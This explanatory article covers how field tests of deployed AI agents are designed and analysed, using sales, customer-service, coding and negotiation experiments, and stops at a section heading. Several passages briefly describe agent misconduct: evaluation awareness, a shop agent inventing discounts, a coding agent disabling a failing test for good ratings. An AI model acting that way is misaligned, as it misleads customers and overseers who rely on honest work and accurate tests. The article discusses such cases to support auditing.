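# Field tests of deployed AI agents: what they measure and how the test changes the setting

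## What is a field test of an AI agent, and what can distort it?

A field test of an AI agent is a deployment in a real setting in which testers deliberately vary something and compare the results across conditions. An AI agent here means a language model that pursues a task over many steps using tools, such as a browser, a payment card or a messaging account. Companies and researchers have run field tests in shops, customer-service departments, marketplaces and social networks to learn how agents behave in real use and what difference they make there. But a test usually adds something to the setting, such as a notice, an observer or a group of paid participants, and the addition can change the behaviour the testers want to measure.

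### An agent in an online shop

Suppose an online clothing shop puts an agent in a chat window to answer customers. A visitor asks whether a jacket is waterproof and can arrive by Friday. The model searches the catalogue, looks up delivery times, writes an answer and may add the jacket to the visitor's basket. To do this, the model needs an *agent scaffold*, which consists of standing instructions, tools, memory and a schedule that determines when it runs.

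*Selling in the Wild* (2026), which tested a sales agent by randomly assigning visitors on 100 websites to different conditions, describes such a scaffold in detail. Every model used the same chat widget and opened with the same greeting, next to a line identifying it as an AI shopping assistant. Each had access to the site's catalogue, prices and policies, refreshed every 24 hours, and had tools to check availability, fill a basket or hand the customer to a human. The same instruction template set out the permitted offers, the tone and the rules for handing over. Because the models shared a scaffold, a difference in sales between two of them could not come from a better search tool or a friendlier greeting.

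The *setting* is what surrounds the agent: the customers, the website, the stock, the payment company, rival shops and any other agents active there. The *test apparatus* is anything added only for the test. In the clothing shop, it might be an extra prompt that asks the model to explain each step, a researcher who reads along, or a voucher for people who agree to try the chat. Many writers call this "test scaffolding", which is easy to confuse with the agent scaffold. Unlike the apparatus, the agent scaffold stays in place after the test ends.

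Some items can belong to either the scaffold or the apparatus. An AI disclosure line is part of the scaffold if the shop means to keep it for good, but part of the apparatus if an ethics board asked for it during the study. The same question applies to a human supervisor. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an Alibaba experiment with a customer-service agent whose ending separated scaffold from apparatus fairly cleanly. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats and closed on 31 August 2024. The next day, the company gave the agent to all its workers, which ended the division between those who had it and those who didn't.

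### Benchmarks, logs and demonstrations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It needs no live setting, but it can include a carefully controlled comparison. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote software that intercepts the pages of a simulated shop before an agent reads them and changes them, for example by altering a price or adding a line that calls a product a best seller. They ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials and compared the agents' choices on altered and unaltered pages, so they could attribute differences to the alterations. The simulation had no customers waiting for orders and no sellers who could respond to the agents.

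A shop that monitors ordinary use by reading its chat logs, by contrast, sees real customers spending real money, but it has not varied anything to test the agent's effect. If visitors who chat buy more than those who do not, the reason may be that people who are about to buy are more likely to have questions. Sometimes a natural experiment helps. This is a change that the researcher did not make but can use as if it were a treatment, such as a technical fault that takes the agent offline for an afternoon.

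A demonstration puts an agent to work in a real place and reports what happened, without a comparison condition. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1966) calls this kind of design a "one-shot case study" and classes it as pre-experimental. In their terms, an experiment requires the researcher to manipulate some variables and observe the effects on others. A demonstration can show that something is possible, such as the shop's agent giving away a jacket, but it can't show whether the shop would have lost more or less stock with a human doing the same job.

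Experiments range gradually from laboratory to field. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, proposed six factors for placing an experiment on this range: the subjects, the information they bring, the goods, the task or trading rules, the stakes, and the environment. They also warned that laboratory "control" may reduce actual control if it is artificial to the subject or the task. For example, if a clothing shop recruits people to chat with its agent and pays for their purchases, the test keeps the real website and goods but removes the real stakes.

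Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a testing sandbox that is closer to a laboratory. Their organisation, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, plans to have large remote panels use commercial AI systems in task-driven scenarios, with proxy tasks in place of dangerous ones. The panels, scenarios and proxy tasks are all apparatus, though they serve the good purpose of protecting participants. Schwartz and Waters distinguish three kinds of knowledge: abstract knowledge from benchmarks, contextual knowledge from local pilots, and systematic knowledge from long-running or multi-site field studies. A field study in their sense may involve only observation, and becomes a field test when someone also varies something.

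### Why study the agent together with its environment?

Much of this work follows a programme proposed in 2019 by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues. Their paper, *Machine behaviour*, called for a science that would study intelligent machines roughly as ethologists study animals. It used "AI agent" loosely, for anything from a credit-scoring formula to a driverless car. The proposal rests partly on the limits of reading code. Companies keep much of their code and data secret, and even people who can see all the code may not be able to predict what a system will do once it interacts with the world and with other systems. The environment may also be changing, perhaps because of the algorithm itself. Rahwan and colleagues therefore wanted the field to centre on randomised experiments and observational methods, and to study machines individually, in groups and mixed with people.

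Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, extend the argument to agents built on language models. They define behaviour as the patterns of action that arise from an agent's interaction with its environment, and conclude that evaluations should assess the "agent-in-environment" rather than the model. In one of their examples, which is similar to the clothing shop, two customer-service agents both earn a "satisfied" rating. One asks questions and works out a solution with the customer, while the other immediately offers a full refund, which may encourage opportunistic complaints later.

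In their notation, *M* is the score and *φ* is the property the tester cares about, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents can have the same *M* but different *φ*, then *M* does not identify *φ*. A behavioural test adds a measurement *B*, drawn from the record of the agent's actions, that differs whenever *φ* does. For the refund agent, a tester could make the complaints harder and count the conversation turns. An agent that behaves the same way across complaints is probably following a script.

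The customer-service agents are invented, but Cherep, Singh and Maes also cite measured cases from robotics. In one, controllers that can only switch fully on or fully off match conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, though such switching could damage a physical machine. Additional scores can reveal some differences between agents. Tracking the cost of refunds, for example, would expose the generous agent within a week. But the position paper's authors argue that two agents may tie on a whole list of scores and still differ in strategy, and that a property has to be discovered before anyone can score it. That seems right, although how much it matters depends on how well a tester can list the relevant properties beforehand. The paper also makes a better case for varying the environment than for live deployment itself, since several of its proposals use simulated customers or altered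 web pages.

In shopping trials by Cherep, Ma and colleagues, a persuasive line under a product's title moved human participants' choices by 9.9 percentage points, and a lower price moved them by 9.4. Across the factors studied, which also included ratings and viewing order, effects on agents reached more than 90 points. The design probably favours large effects, because the agents had to choose between two similar products and, in the main trials, had no stated user preferences to follow. Still, if one sentence on a page can shift choices, testers have reason to test agents in their environment, but they should not assume that a sentence they add to it is harmless.

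### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians define an agent's effect on sales in terms of potential outcomes, a framework that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits largely to Donald Rubin. For one unit, here a visitor to the shop, *Y*(1) is what they would spend with the agent in the chat window, and *Y*(0) is what they would spend without it. The treatment effect for that visitor is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to another condition. For example, an agent may raise sales compared with a page that offers no help but lower them compared with a good shop assistant.

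Nobody can observe both values, because the visitor either met the agent on that occasion or did not. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One way around it is to expose the same unit to both conditions in turn. This works for a light switch, but it assumes that the response is stable over time and that neither the earlier condition nor the measurement changes the unit. A tester can restart software from a saved state, but on Tuesday cannot undo the effect on a customer of having bought the jacket on Monday.

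The other way is to estimate the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over many visitors, rather than its value for a single visitor. An invented example with four visitors shows why it matters which visitors meet the agent. Amounts are in euros.

| Visitor | *Y*(0), no agent | *Y*(1), agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The average effect is 10. Now suppose the shop opens the chat window only for A and B, the visitors who already have something in their basket. They spend 45 on average while C and D spend 5, so the agent appears to add 40. When the effect is the same for everyone, the apparent difference equals the true effect plus the gap between what the two groups would have spent without the agent, here 10 plus 30.

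Random assignment removes that gap on average. There are six ways to pick two of the four visitors for the agent, and they give differences of 40, 20, 10, 10, 0 and −20, with a mean of 10, the true effect. With four visitors, any single draw can be far from the true effect, but with many thousands the chance imbalance becomes small. In Holland's terms, randomisation makes the condition independent of *Y*(1) and *Y*(0), so the visitors who meet the agent can stand in for all visitors with the agent, and the rest for all visitors without it. The average can still mislead about individuals. For example, if the agent helps newcomers and annoys regulars, the average effect may not describe either group.

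Writing a single *Y*(1) for each visitor assumes that there is only one such value. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, an article on methods in epidemiology, splits this "stable unit treatment value assumption" into two requirements. A treatment must have the same effect however the unit came to receive it, and the effect on one unit must not depend on what other units receive. A violation of the second requirement is called interference. The first requirement gets less attention, but it matters here because a visitor who finds the chat window on their own and one who arrives through a recruitment advert may be getting different treatments under the same name.

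*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes two further terms from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Internal validity* concerns whether the treatment caused the observed difference, and *external validity* concerns whether the causal relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. The guidelines address trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, but their list of threats to validity also applies to tests of agents. For example, even with random assignment, internal validity suffers if the developer updates the model halfway through a study or if customers in the comparison group consult a chatbot of their own.

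### Three routes of distortion

The same notation can include the apparatus. *Y*(1, test) and *Y*(0, test) are a visitor's spending while the apparatus is in place, and *Y*(1, ordinary) and *Y*(0, ordinary) are spending without it. A field test estimates the average of *Y*(1, test) − *Y*(0, test), but the shop wants to know the average of *Y*(1, ordinary) − *Y*(0, ordinary).

If a research notice on the website reduces spending by 2 euros per visitor in both conditions, the difference between the conditions stays the same and the test still gives the right answer. If the notice makes people wary of the agent in particular, the difference changes. The result is then sound for a shop with a notice but loses external validity, because it may not hold for a shop without one. If an employee corrects the agent's messages during the test and nobody does anything similar in the comparison condition,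 the difference measures the combined effect of the agent and the employee. When the tester wants a rate rather than a difference, such as how often the agent misleads a customer, any effect the test setup has on that rate remains in the result.

**The test setup can change the agent's behaviour.** A language model responds to all the text in its input, including any extra prompts or supervisor messages. An instruction to justify every step may therefore change what the agent does, while logging that runs outside the model's input should not. A special case is evaluation awareness, in which an agent recognises that it is being tested or says it suspects so.

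**The test setup changes the people and systems in the setting.** Customers who learn that researchers will read the chat may be more polite, or leave out the embarrassing part of a complaint. A change in behaviour caused by being observed or measured is called reactivity. People who chat for a voucher may ask questions that no buyer would ask. A payment company's systems may also block a burst of unusual orders. Rahwan and colleagues warned in 2019 that experiments in real-world settings could alter the behaviour of the whole system and harm its normal users.

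**The agents change a setting that they share.** This can happen even without any apparatus. Suppose the shop has 100 jackets left and splits its visitors into two equal groups. Without an agent, each group would buy 50. A quick, persuasive agent leads its group to buy 60, leaving only 40 for the other group. Comparing the groups suggests that the agent added 20 sales, but the shop would have sold all 100 jackets without it. Random assignment does not fix this, because both groups buy from the same stock. A tiny test, in which the agent serves one visitor in a hundred, does not fix it either. Such a test hardly affects the stock and may measure the agent's effect at that scale quite well, but still give a poor forecast of what happens when every visitor has an agent.

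## What can randomised deployments measure?

What a randomised deployment can measure depends on what the testers randomised, what each condition contained and which outcomes they recorded. Three experiments made these choices differently. *Selling in the Wild* randomised website visitors, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* randomised customer-service workers at Alibaba, and *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) randomised individual conversations with a coding agent.

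| Experiment | Unit assigned | Conditions | Size | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selling in the Wild* | Visitor | No agent, two sales agents, human chat on 20 sites | 14.8 million visitors | Revenue, purchases |
| *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* | Worker | Supervised agent, no agent | 647 workers, 680,676 chats | Chat length, repeat contacts, ratings |
| Chen and colleagues | Conversation | Pairs of agent versions | About 15,000 users, 36,000 sessions | Star ratings |

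### Sales agents on 100 websites

The sales experiment ran from 1 May to 30 September 2026 and tested two agents in the same scaffold. One was Javo, an open-weight model that the company AISO Boost had trained further on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The other ran on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On 80 sites, 20% of visitors met no agent, 40% met Javo and 40% met the GPT-5.2 agent. On the other 20 sites, where staff already answered live chats, 10% of visitors met no agent, and Javo, the GPT-5.2 agent and the human staff each served 30%. A returning visitor always got the same condition as before.

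The main comparison was an intention-to-treat analysis, which counted everyone assigned to a condition, whether or not they used the chat. This matters because only about 8% of visitors wrote to an agent, and those who did were probably keener to buy than the rest. Javo raised revenue per visitor by an average of 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%) across the 85 sites that took orders or bookings. For a new site of the same kind, *Selling in the Wild* predicts an effect between 2.3% and 17.7%.

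The study could limit its comparison of the two agents to visitors who used the chat, because neither model could influence who started a conversation. Both agents had the same greeting, and visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything. The shares of visitors who started a conversation were 8.07% and 8.06%. Among these visitors, purchases were 21.6% more frequent with Javo (16.9% to 26.3%). The paper attributes the gap to the model alone, but the GPT-5.2 agent's instructions also included an extra page of advice written by a sales trainer, so strictly the study compared two combinations of model and prompt.

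The comparison with human staff is weaker. Of the visitors who chatted, 11.26% bought something with Javo and 11.20% with a person. The interval for the relative difference runs from −5.0% to +6.0%, so a large shortfall for Javo is unlikely. But the two chat windows looked different from the start, and only 5.80% of visitors in the human condition wrote a message, so the people who chatted with Javo may have differed from those who chatted with staff.

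Benjamin Tannenbaum, the sole author, is the founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, and many of the sites came through his network of clients and agencies. He claims no independent statistical review, no registration of the study and no outside ethics approval. This makes the paper's internal consistency more important than usual, and several of its figures fit together badly:

- Javo's revenue per visitor was 10.0% above no agent and 16.9% above the GPT-5.2 agent. Together these imply that the GPT-5.2 agent sold about 6% *less* than no agent at all (1.100 / 1.169 ≈ 0.94). The paper doesn't report that comparison, which is the one a shop considering an ordinary model would want.
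- The 16.9% looks too large. On the paper's planning assumptions, visitors who chat make a little under 30% of all purchases, so 21.6% more purchases among them would raise the total by about 6%, unless their orders also became much bigger. The paper itself had expected 1% to 4%.
- The revenue measure subtracts refunds up to 30 October, but the paper appeared before that date.
- The plan allowed Javo to fall up to 10% short of human staff and still count as "non-inferior", while the results use a margin of 7%. This one is harmless, since the lower bound of −5.0% satisfies both.

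None of this shows that the headline result is wrong. The design is good, and an agent could plausibly raise sales by a few per cent. But someone with access to the data and no stake in the product still needs to check the 10% figure.

### Pre-period adjustment and the A/A test

Before the experiment, from 1 March to 30 April, the sites recorded visits and purchases without any agent. The study used this period to reduce chance variation and to test its equipment.

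Even with random assignment, one group may happen to contain more big spenders. Earlier spending helps to reveal such an imbalance. Let *Y* be a visitor's spending during the test, *X* their spending in the pre-period and *X̄* the average of *X* over all visitors. The adjusted outcome is

*Y* − *θ*(*X* − *X̄*), where *θ* = Cov(*Y*, *X*) / Var(*X*).

The coefficient *θ* is the slope of the line that best predicts spending during the test from earlier spending. The adjustment lowers the spending figures of people who always spend a lot and raises those of people who always spend little.

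The four visitors to the clothing shop would spend 40, 30, 10 and 0 euros without the agent, and 10 euros more each with it. Suppose they spent 35, 25, 15 and 5 euros in the pre-period. The slope that predicts their no-agent spending from their pre-period spending is 1.4. For each of the six ways of choosing two visitors to get the agent, the adjustment subtracts 1.4 times the gap in pre-period spending between the groups.

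| Visitors given the agent | Raw difference | Gap in earlier spending | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| A and C | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| A and D | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B and C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B and D | 0 | −10 | 14 |
| C and D | −20 | −20 | 8 |

The raw and adjusted differences both average 10, the true effect, but the raw ones range from −20 to 40 and the adjusted ones only from 6 to 14. Adjustment doesn't change the average because random assignment makes the gap in earlier spending zero on average. The method works only if the agent could not have affected *X*, so *X* can be earlier spending but not the number of pages a visitor views during the experiment.

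*From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method has been widely used since 2013 under the name CUPED. The share of variance it removes equals the square of the correlation between *X* and *Y* (*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, 2015). The correlation of 0.99 in the example is higher than any real shop will see. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, which has about the same effect as having a third more visitors.

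*Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments have no earlier data, or have data unrelated to the outcome. A shop has no earlier data on new visitors, for example. *Selling in the Wild* assigned them the site's average, which leaves their outcomes unadjusted, and it does not report how much variance the method removed overall.

A poorly chosen slope can even increase the standard error. In *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the common practice of using one slope for all conditions, as the sales experiment did. They report that this more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They recommend a separate slope for each condition and, with more than two conditions, an *X̄* calculated across all of them.

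The second use of the pre-period was an A/A test. The software divides visitors into groups as it will in the real experiment, but everyone sees the same site. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from chance or from a fault, such as a system losing some of one group's purchases.

The test passed on 98 of the 100 sites, but the paper does not state the threshold for passing, which affects how reassuring this result is. At the usual 5% threshold, about five sites in 100 would fail by chance, so two failures would be fewer than expected. At 0.1%, the threshold the study used to check whether each group had the right number of visitors, two failures would almost certainly mean real faults. The visitor check found a fault on two sites, where a consent banner had recorded events twice, and the study excluded the affected sessions.

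An A/A test run before launch also cannot detect problems that the chat window introduces, such as a slower page or interference with the recording of purchases. Neither the A/A test nor the adjustment addresses people behaving differently because a study is under way.

### A bundled treatment at Alibaba

Alibaba assigned the agent by worker rather than by customer. On its Taobao marketplace, 302 customer-service workers received the agent and 345 did not. The treatment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, with the first two weeks of August as a baseline. The analysis used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in results among workers with the agent to the change among workers without it. This removes the effect of stable differences between workers, such as one person being faster than another.

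The agent handled only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of chats. Workers in the treatment group supervised it and dealt with all other chats themselves. The table gives the estimated effects, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Ratings run from one to five, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

| Chats | Length | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
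|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.1% (−4.5 to −1.8) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) |
| Suitable for the agent | −15.5% (−20.6 to −10.0) | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
| Not suitable | −1.8% (−3.1 to −0.4) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) |

Customers clearly liked the service less in the chats open to the agent. The paper concludes that repeat contacts barely changed, but the interval includes an increase of five points, and an alternative analysis by worker and hour found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

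The bottom row shows why the unit of assignment matters. Workers with the agent also did slightly better in chats that the agent never touched, apparently because they switched between conversations less often. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead, each worker would have handled chats with and without the agent, and some of this benefit would have carried over to the chats without it. However, assigning workers reduces the effective sample size because one worker's chats resemble each other. Precision therefore depends much more on the number of workers than on the number of chats.

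These workers received a language model along with a system for handing its chats over to them. Two algorithms monitored each of the agent's chats, one for signs of frustration and one for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and passed chats with either problem to the worker. Workers could also step in on their own. People took over 7,541 of the 11,507 chats that the agent began, or about two in three.

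The new process also came with a different pay rule. Workers normally earned a rate per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus. For chats suitable for the agent, they earned the rate without the bonus, so a poor rating no longer lowered their pay. The paper is unclear on whether this rule also applied to the comparison group. If it did not, some of the drop in ratings may come from the pay rule rather than the agent.

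The estimate of −0.41 is therefore the combined effect of the agent, the supervisor, the monitoring algorithms and possibly the pay rule. This is the right estimate for a company deciding whether to adopt the whole package. It doesn't isolate how well the agent serves customers, and as a measure of that it could be too high or too low, since supervisors may have rescued bad chats or neglected them.

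*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* tries to separate the bundled effects by matching the agent's chats with similar ones handled only by people. When no person took over from the agent, chats were about 48% shorter and ratings were 0.86 points lower. (The paper reports a 64.6% time saving, but that figure is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale.) When the algorithm had detected frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and workers put in less effort after taking over.

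These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because nobody randomised who took over which chat. Frustration develops during a conversation, but the matching used only what was known at the start, such as the type of problem and the tone of the first message, so it could not identify the human-handled chats that would also have gone badly. To isolate the effects of the agent, the supervision and the pay rule, a study would have to randomise each separately, with many more workers to fill the extra conditions.

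The technology is also old. The paper dates from May 2026, but Alibaba built the system in May 2024 on an unnamed language model. The drop in ratings is weak evidence of how customers would receive an agent built today. The finding that people try less hard when they inherit an angry customer may hold for longer, because it concerns the workers more than the model.

### Coding agents and predicted ratings

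Chen and colleagues, several of whom belong to the company behind the open-source coding agent OpenHands, ran experiments on that agent. They randomly assigned one version of the agent to each new conversation and kept it for the whole conversation, so the same user could get different versions in different conversations. After each piece of work, users were asked in the chat window to rate it from one to five stars. The experiments tested three kinds of change: the underlying model, whether users saw the agent's plan, and how soon the agent condensed its memory of a long conversation.

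Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, 1,747 in all. To get more out of the rest, the team developed a method called PULSE. They trained a statistical model to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to a shared repository. For each version of the agent, the estimated average rating is then

average actual rating + *λ* × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions).

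Suppose the rated sessions average 4.0 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.2 for those sessions and 4.1 for the unrated ones. The rated sessions were apparently a slightly favourable sample, so with *λ* = 1 the estimate falls to 3.9. The weight *λ* shrinks towards zero when the predictions are poor. The predictions don't have to be accurate on average, because if the model always predicts half a star too high, the error is the same in both terms and cancels. This is the same idea as pre-period adjustment, with a predicted rating in place of earlier spending.

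The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues found the two similar on most features, but users who gave ratings sent noticeably more messages.

A bigger problem is the paper's claim that PULSE narrowed confidence intervals by nearly 40% on average. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.29. A correlation of that size reduces variance by about 8% at best (0.29 squared), which would narrow an interval by about 4%. A 40% narrowing would require a correlation of around 0.8. This discrepancy could arise if the team applied the prediction model to the same sessions used to train it. The model would then look far more accurate than it is, and the reported intervals would be too narrow.

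It is therefore safer to rely on the actual ratings alone. They give a clear result in only one of the four comparisons, where satisfaction was 7.5% lower with OpenAI's GPT-5 than with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (−13.6% to −1.3%). The advantages of Claude Sonnet 4 over its predecessor, and of showing users a plan, become statistically significant only with the predicted ratings. All these models date from 2025.

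GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven coding benchmarks in the paper, but users and benchmarks favoured different models on three of the seven types of task. The largest gap was in writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19.0% ahead on the benchmark and 17.9% behind with users. Some task types have as few as 35 ratings, so the individual figures are rough.

Chen and colleagues also describe an "anti-correlation" between benchmark results and ratings for these two models, printed as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. The seven pairs of numbers in their own table give a correlation of about +0.30, but seven pairs are too few for any of these values to mean much. The evidence supports the claim that users can prefer the model with worse benchmark scores, but not that higher scores go with lower satisfaction.

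The star ratings also leave it unclear why users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. In rated sessions, users sent about 14 messages with GPT-5, compared with 19 with Claude Sonnet 4, and 45% of GPT-5 sessions included a code push, compared with 61%. The authors interpret this as users giving up. Yet their labels show GPT-5 misunderstanding users less often, in 18% of sessions compared with 28%. Those labels are based on users' messages, so an agent looks better when users leave without complaining.

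### How many cases does rare misconduct take?

Sales and satisfaction are reasonable measures of everyday performance, but they can miss misconduct or even reward it. A shopping agent that invents a discount will probably please the customer and close the sale. A coding agent that disables a failing test may earn five stars from a user who doesn't notice. Evaluators have to look for such behaviour directly, and if it is rare, they have to check many cases.

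In *Selling in the Wild*, auditors who did not know which agent they were reading examined a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each agent, plus any that customers or automated monitors had flagged. They reported no unauthorised offers by Javo and three by the GPT-5.2 agent.

What does zero in 2,000 tell us? If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no misconduct in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

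(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. With *n* = 2,000, the bound is 0.15%. About 452,000 visitors chatted with Javo during the study, so an audit that finds no unauthorised offers is compatible with as many as 680 conversations containing one.

To rule out an incident rate above 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 3,000 cases without an incident. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000, and 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000. Comparing two agents takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly 23,500 audited conversations per agent. If both sales agents made unauthorised offers at the same rate, all three incidents would come from the GPT-5.2 agent one time in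 eight, so the audit is weak evidence that Javo is safer.

Even these numbers are optimistic. If auditors catch only half of the violations, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Conversations are also not fully independent. A mistake in one shop's list of permitted offers could produce the same false discount repeatedly on that site alone, and 2,000 audited conversations amount to only 20 per site. The study's monitoring for unauthorised discounts led to a pause of one agent on two sites, for a total of five site-days. The paper does not state which agent.

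The bound also applies only to the kind of conversation sampled. Ordinary shoppers rarely try to talk a chatbot into a discount, so even a very large sample of their chats with no failures would be little evidence of how an agent responds to someone who does.

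## What happens when the agents under test affect one another?

Suppose an online market has 100 sellers, each with one item and an agent to sell it, and 60 buyers who each want one item. A tester gives a strong agent to 50 sellers picked at random and a weak agent to the other 50. The strong agents sell 40 of their 50 items and the weak agents sell 20 of theirs, a gap of 40 percentage points. Giving every seller the strong agent would not raise total sales, because there are still only 60 buyers. The market would sell 60 items, the same number as if every seller had the weak agent.

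The error comes from interference between the sellers, so two potential outcomes for each are not enough. Let *Y*(*d*, *s*) be a seller's chance of making a sale, where *d* is 1 for a strong agent and 0 for a weak one, and *s* is the share of all sellers who have a strong agent. Three different effects then come out of the same example:

| Effect | Definition | Value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
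| Direct effect, when half have strong agents | *Y*(1, 0.5) − *Y*(0, 0.5) | 80 − 40 = +40 |
| Spillover onto sellers with weak agents | *Y*(0, 0.5) − *Y*(0, 0) | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| Total effect of full rollout | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 60 − 60 = 0 |

The test correctly measured the direct effect, which is what a seller would want to know when deciding whether to pay for a strong agent while half of their rivals have one. The operator needs the total effect, which cannot be estimated from the test. Tests inside a single shop have the same limitation. For instance, the sales experiment on 100 websites could not have detected purchases that its agents took from other shops.

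Interference can also make an agent look worse than it is. If strong agents draw new buyers to the market, weak agents sell more too, and the difference in sales between the two groups understates the benefit of using a strong agent.

Sales can move between agents for reasons unrelated to the quality of the offer. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which language models shopped on behalf of customers, the first proposal to arrive won 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never won. If a test in that market gave half the businesses a faster agent, those businesses would have a large advantage, but it would disappear once every business was equally fast.

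### Four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real goods and varied the agents' strength. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees at the AI company's San Francisco office let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers became part of the agent's standing instructions. The agents traded on the office messaging platform Slack, where a program called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

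Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest.

| Market | Agents | Visible to participants | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Opus | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, 50% chance of each | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, 50% chance of each | No | No |
| D | All Opus | No | No |

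Participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after answering a survey. Market A produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. An advantage of testing software is that researchers can hold a market four times without the traders remembering the other runs, which would be impossible with the same group of people.

To estimate the effect of the model on the number of deals, Anthropic used a regression with person fixed effects on markets B and C:

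deals(*i*, *r*) = *a*(*i*) + *b* × Opus(*i*, *r*) + error.

Here *i* is a person, *r* is a market, and Opus(*i*, *r*) is 1 if that person had an Opus agent in that market and 0 if they had Haiku. The fixed effect *a*(*i*) is each person's baseline, which accounts for everything that stays the same between markets, such as how desirable their belongings are. Suppose Ana makes eight deals with Opus and six with Haiku, while Ben makes four and two. Ana has better things to sell, but each of them makes two more deals with Opus, so *b* is 2. People who had the same model in both markets don't help estimate *b*, because their baseline absorbs any effect of the model.

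The estimate was 2.07 extra deals with Opus. This is large, since the average participant took part in about 5.7 deals per market (782 deals in all, with two parties each, spread over 69 people and four markets). Adjusting for one market being busier than the other raised the estimate only slightly, to 2.11.

The table gives the main estimates. The approximate 95% intervals follow from the published estimates and p-values.

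| Opus compared with Haiku | Estimate | p-value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells (percentage points) | +6.6 | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Price when Opus sells | +$2.68 | 0.030 | $0.3 to $5.1 |
| Price when Opus buys | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.4 to −$0.5 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

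The price estimates use a baseline for each item instead of each person, and they are sizable relative to the median price of $12. A simpler comparison covered only the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other. These items sold for $3.64 more with Opus (p = 0.011). A broken folding bike sold between the same two people for $65 in one market and $38 in the other.

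Random assignment protects the estimate for deals better than the estimates for prices, because a price exists only if two agents reach a deal, and the deals were not randomly assigned. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may overstate the model's effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

The prices by pairing are even harder to interpret, because they are plain averages over different items. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, against $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The difference of $5.55 is more than twice the $2.45 that the regression attributes to the buyer's model. Opus agents may drive especially hard bargains against Haiku, or Haiku agents may have bought more expensive things.

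Laboratory studies also found that the stronger model gets more of the money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain bargaining, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $931 as the seller, while the smaller GPT-5-mini earned $562 as the buyer. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.2 earned $824 and GPT-5-mini $680. Their combined earnings were almost the same in both cases, at $1,493 and $1,504. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's, but Project Deal's prices do not show this asymmetry.

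### Did people notice the weaker agent?

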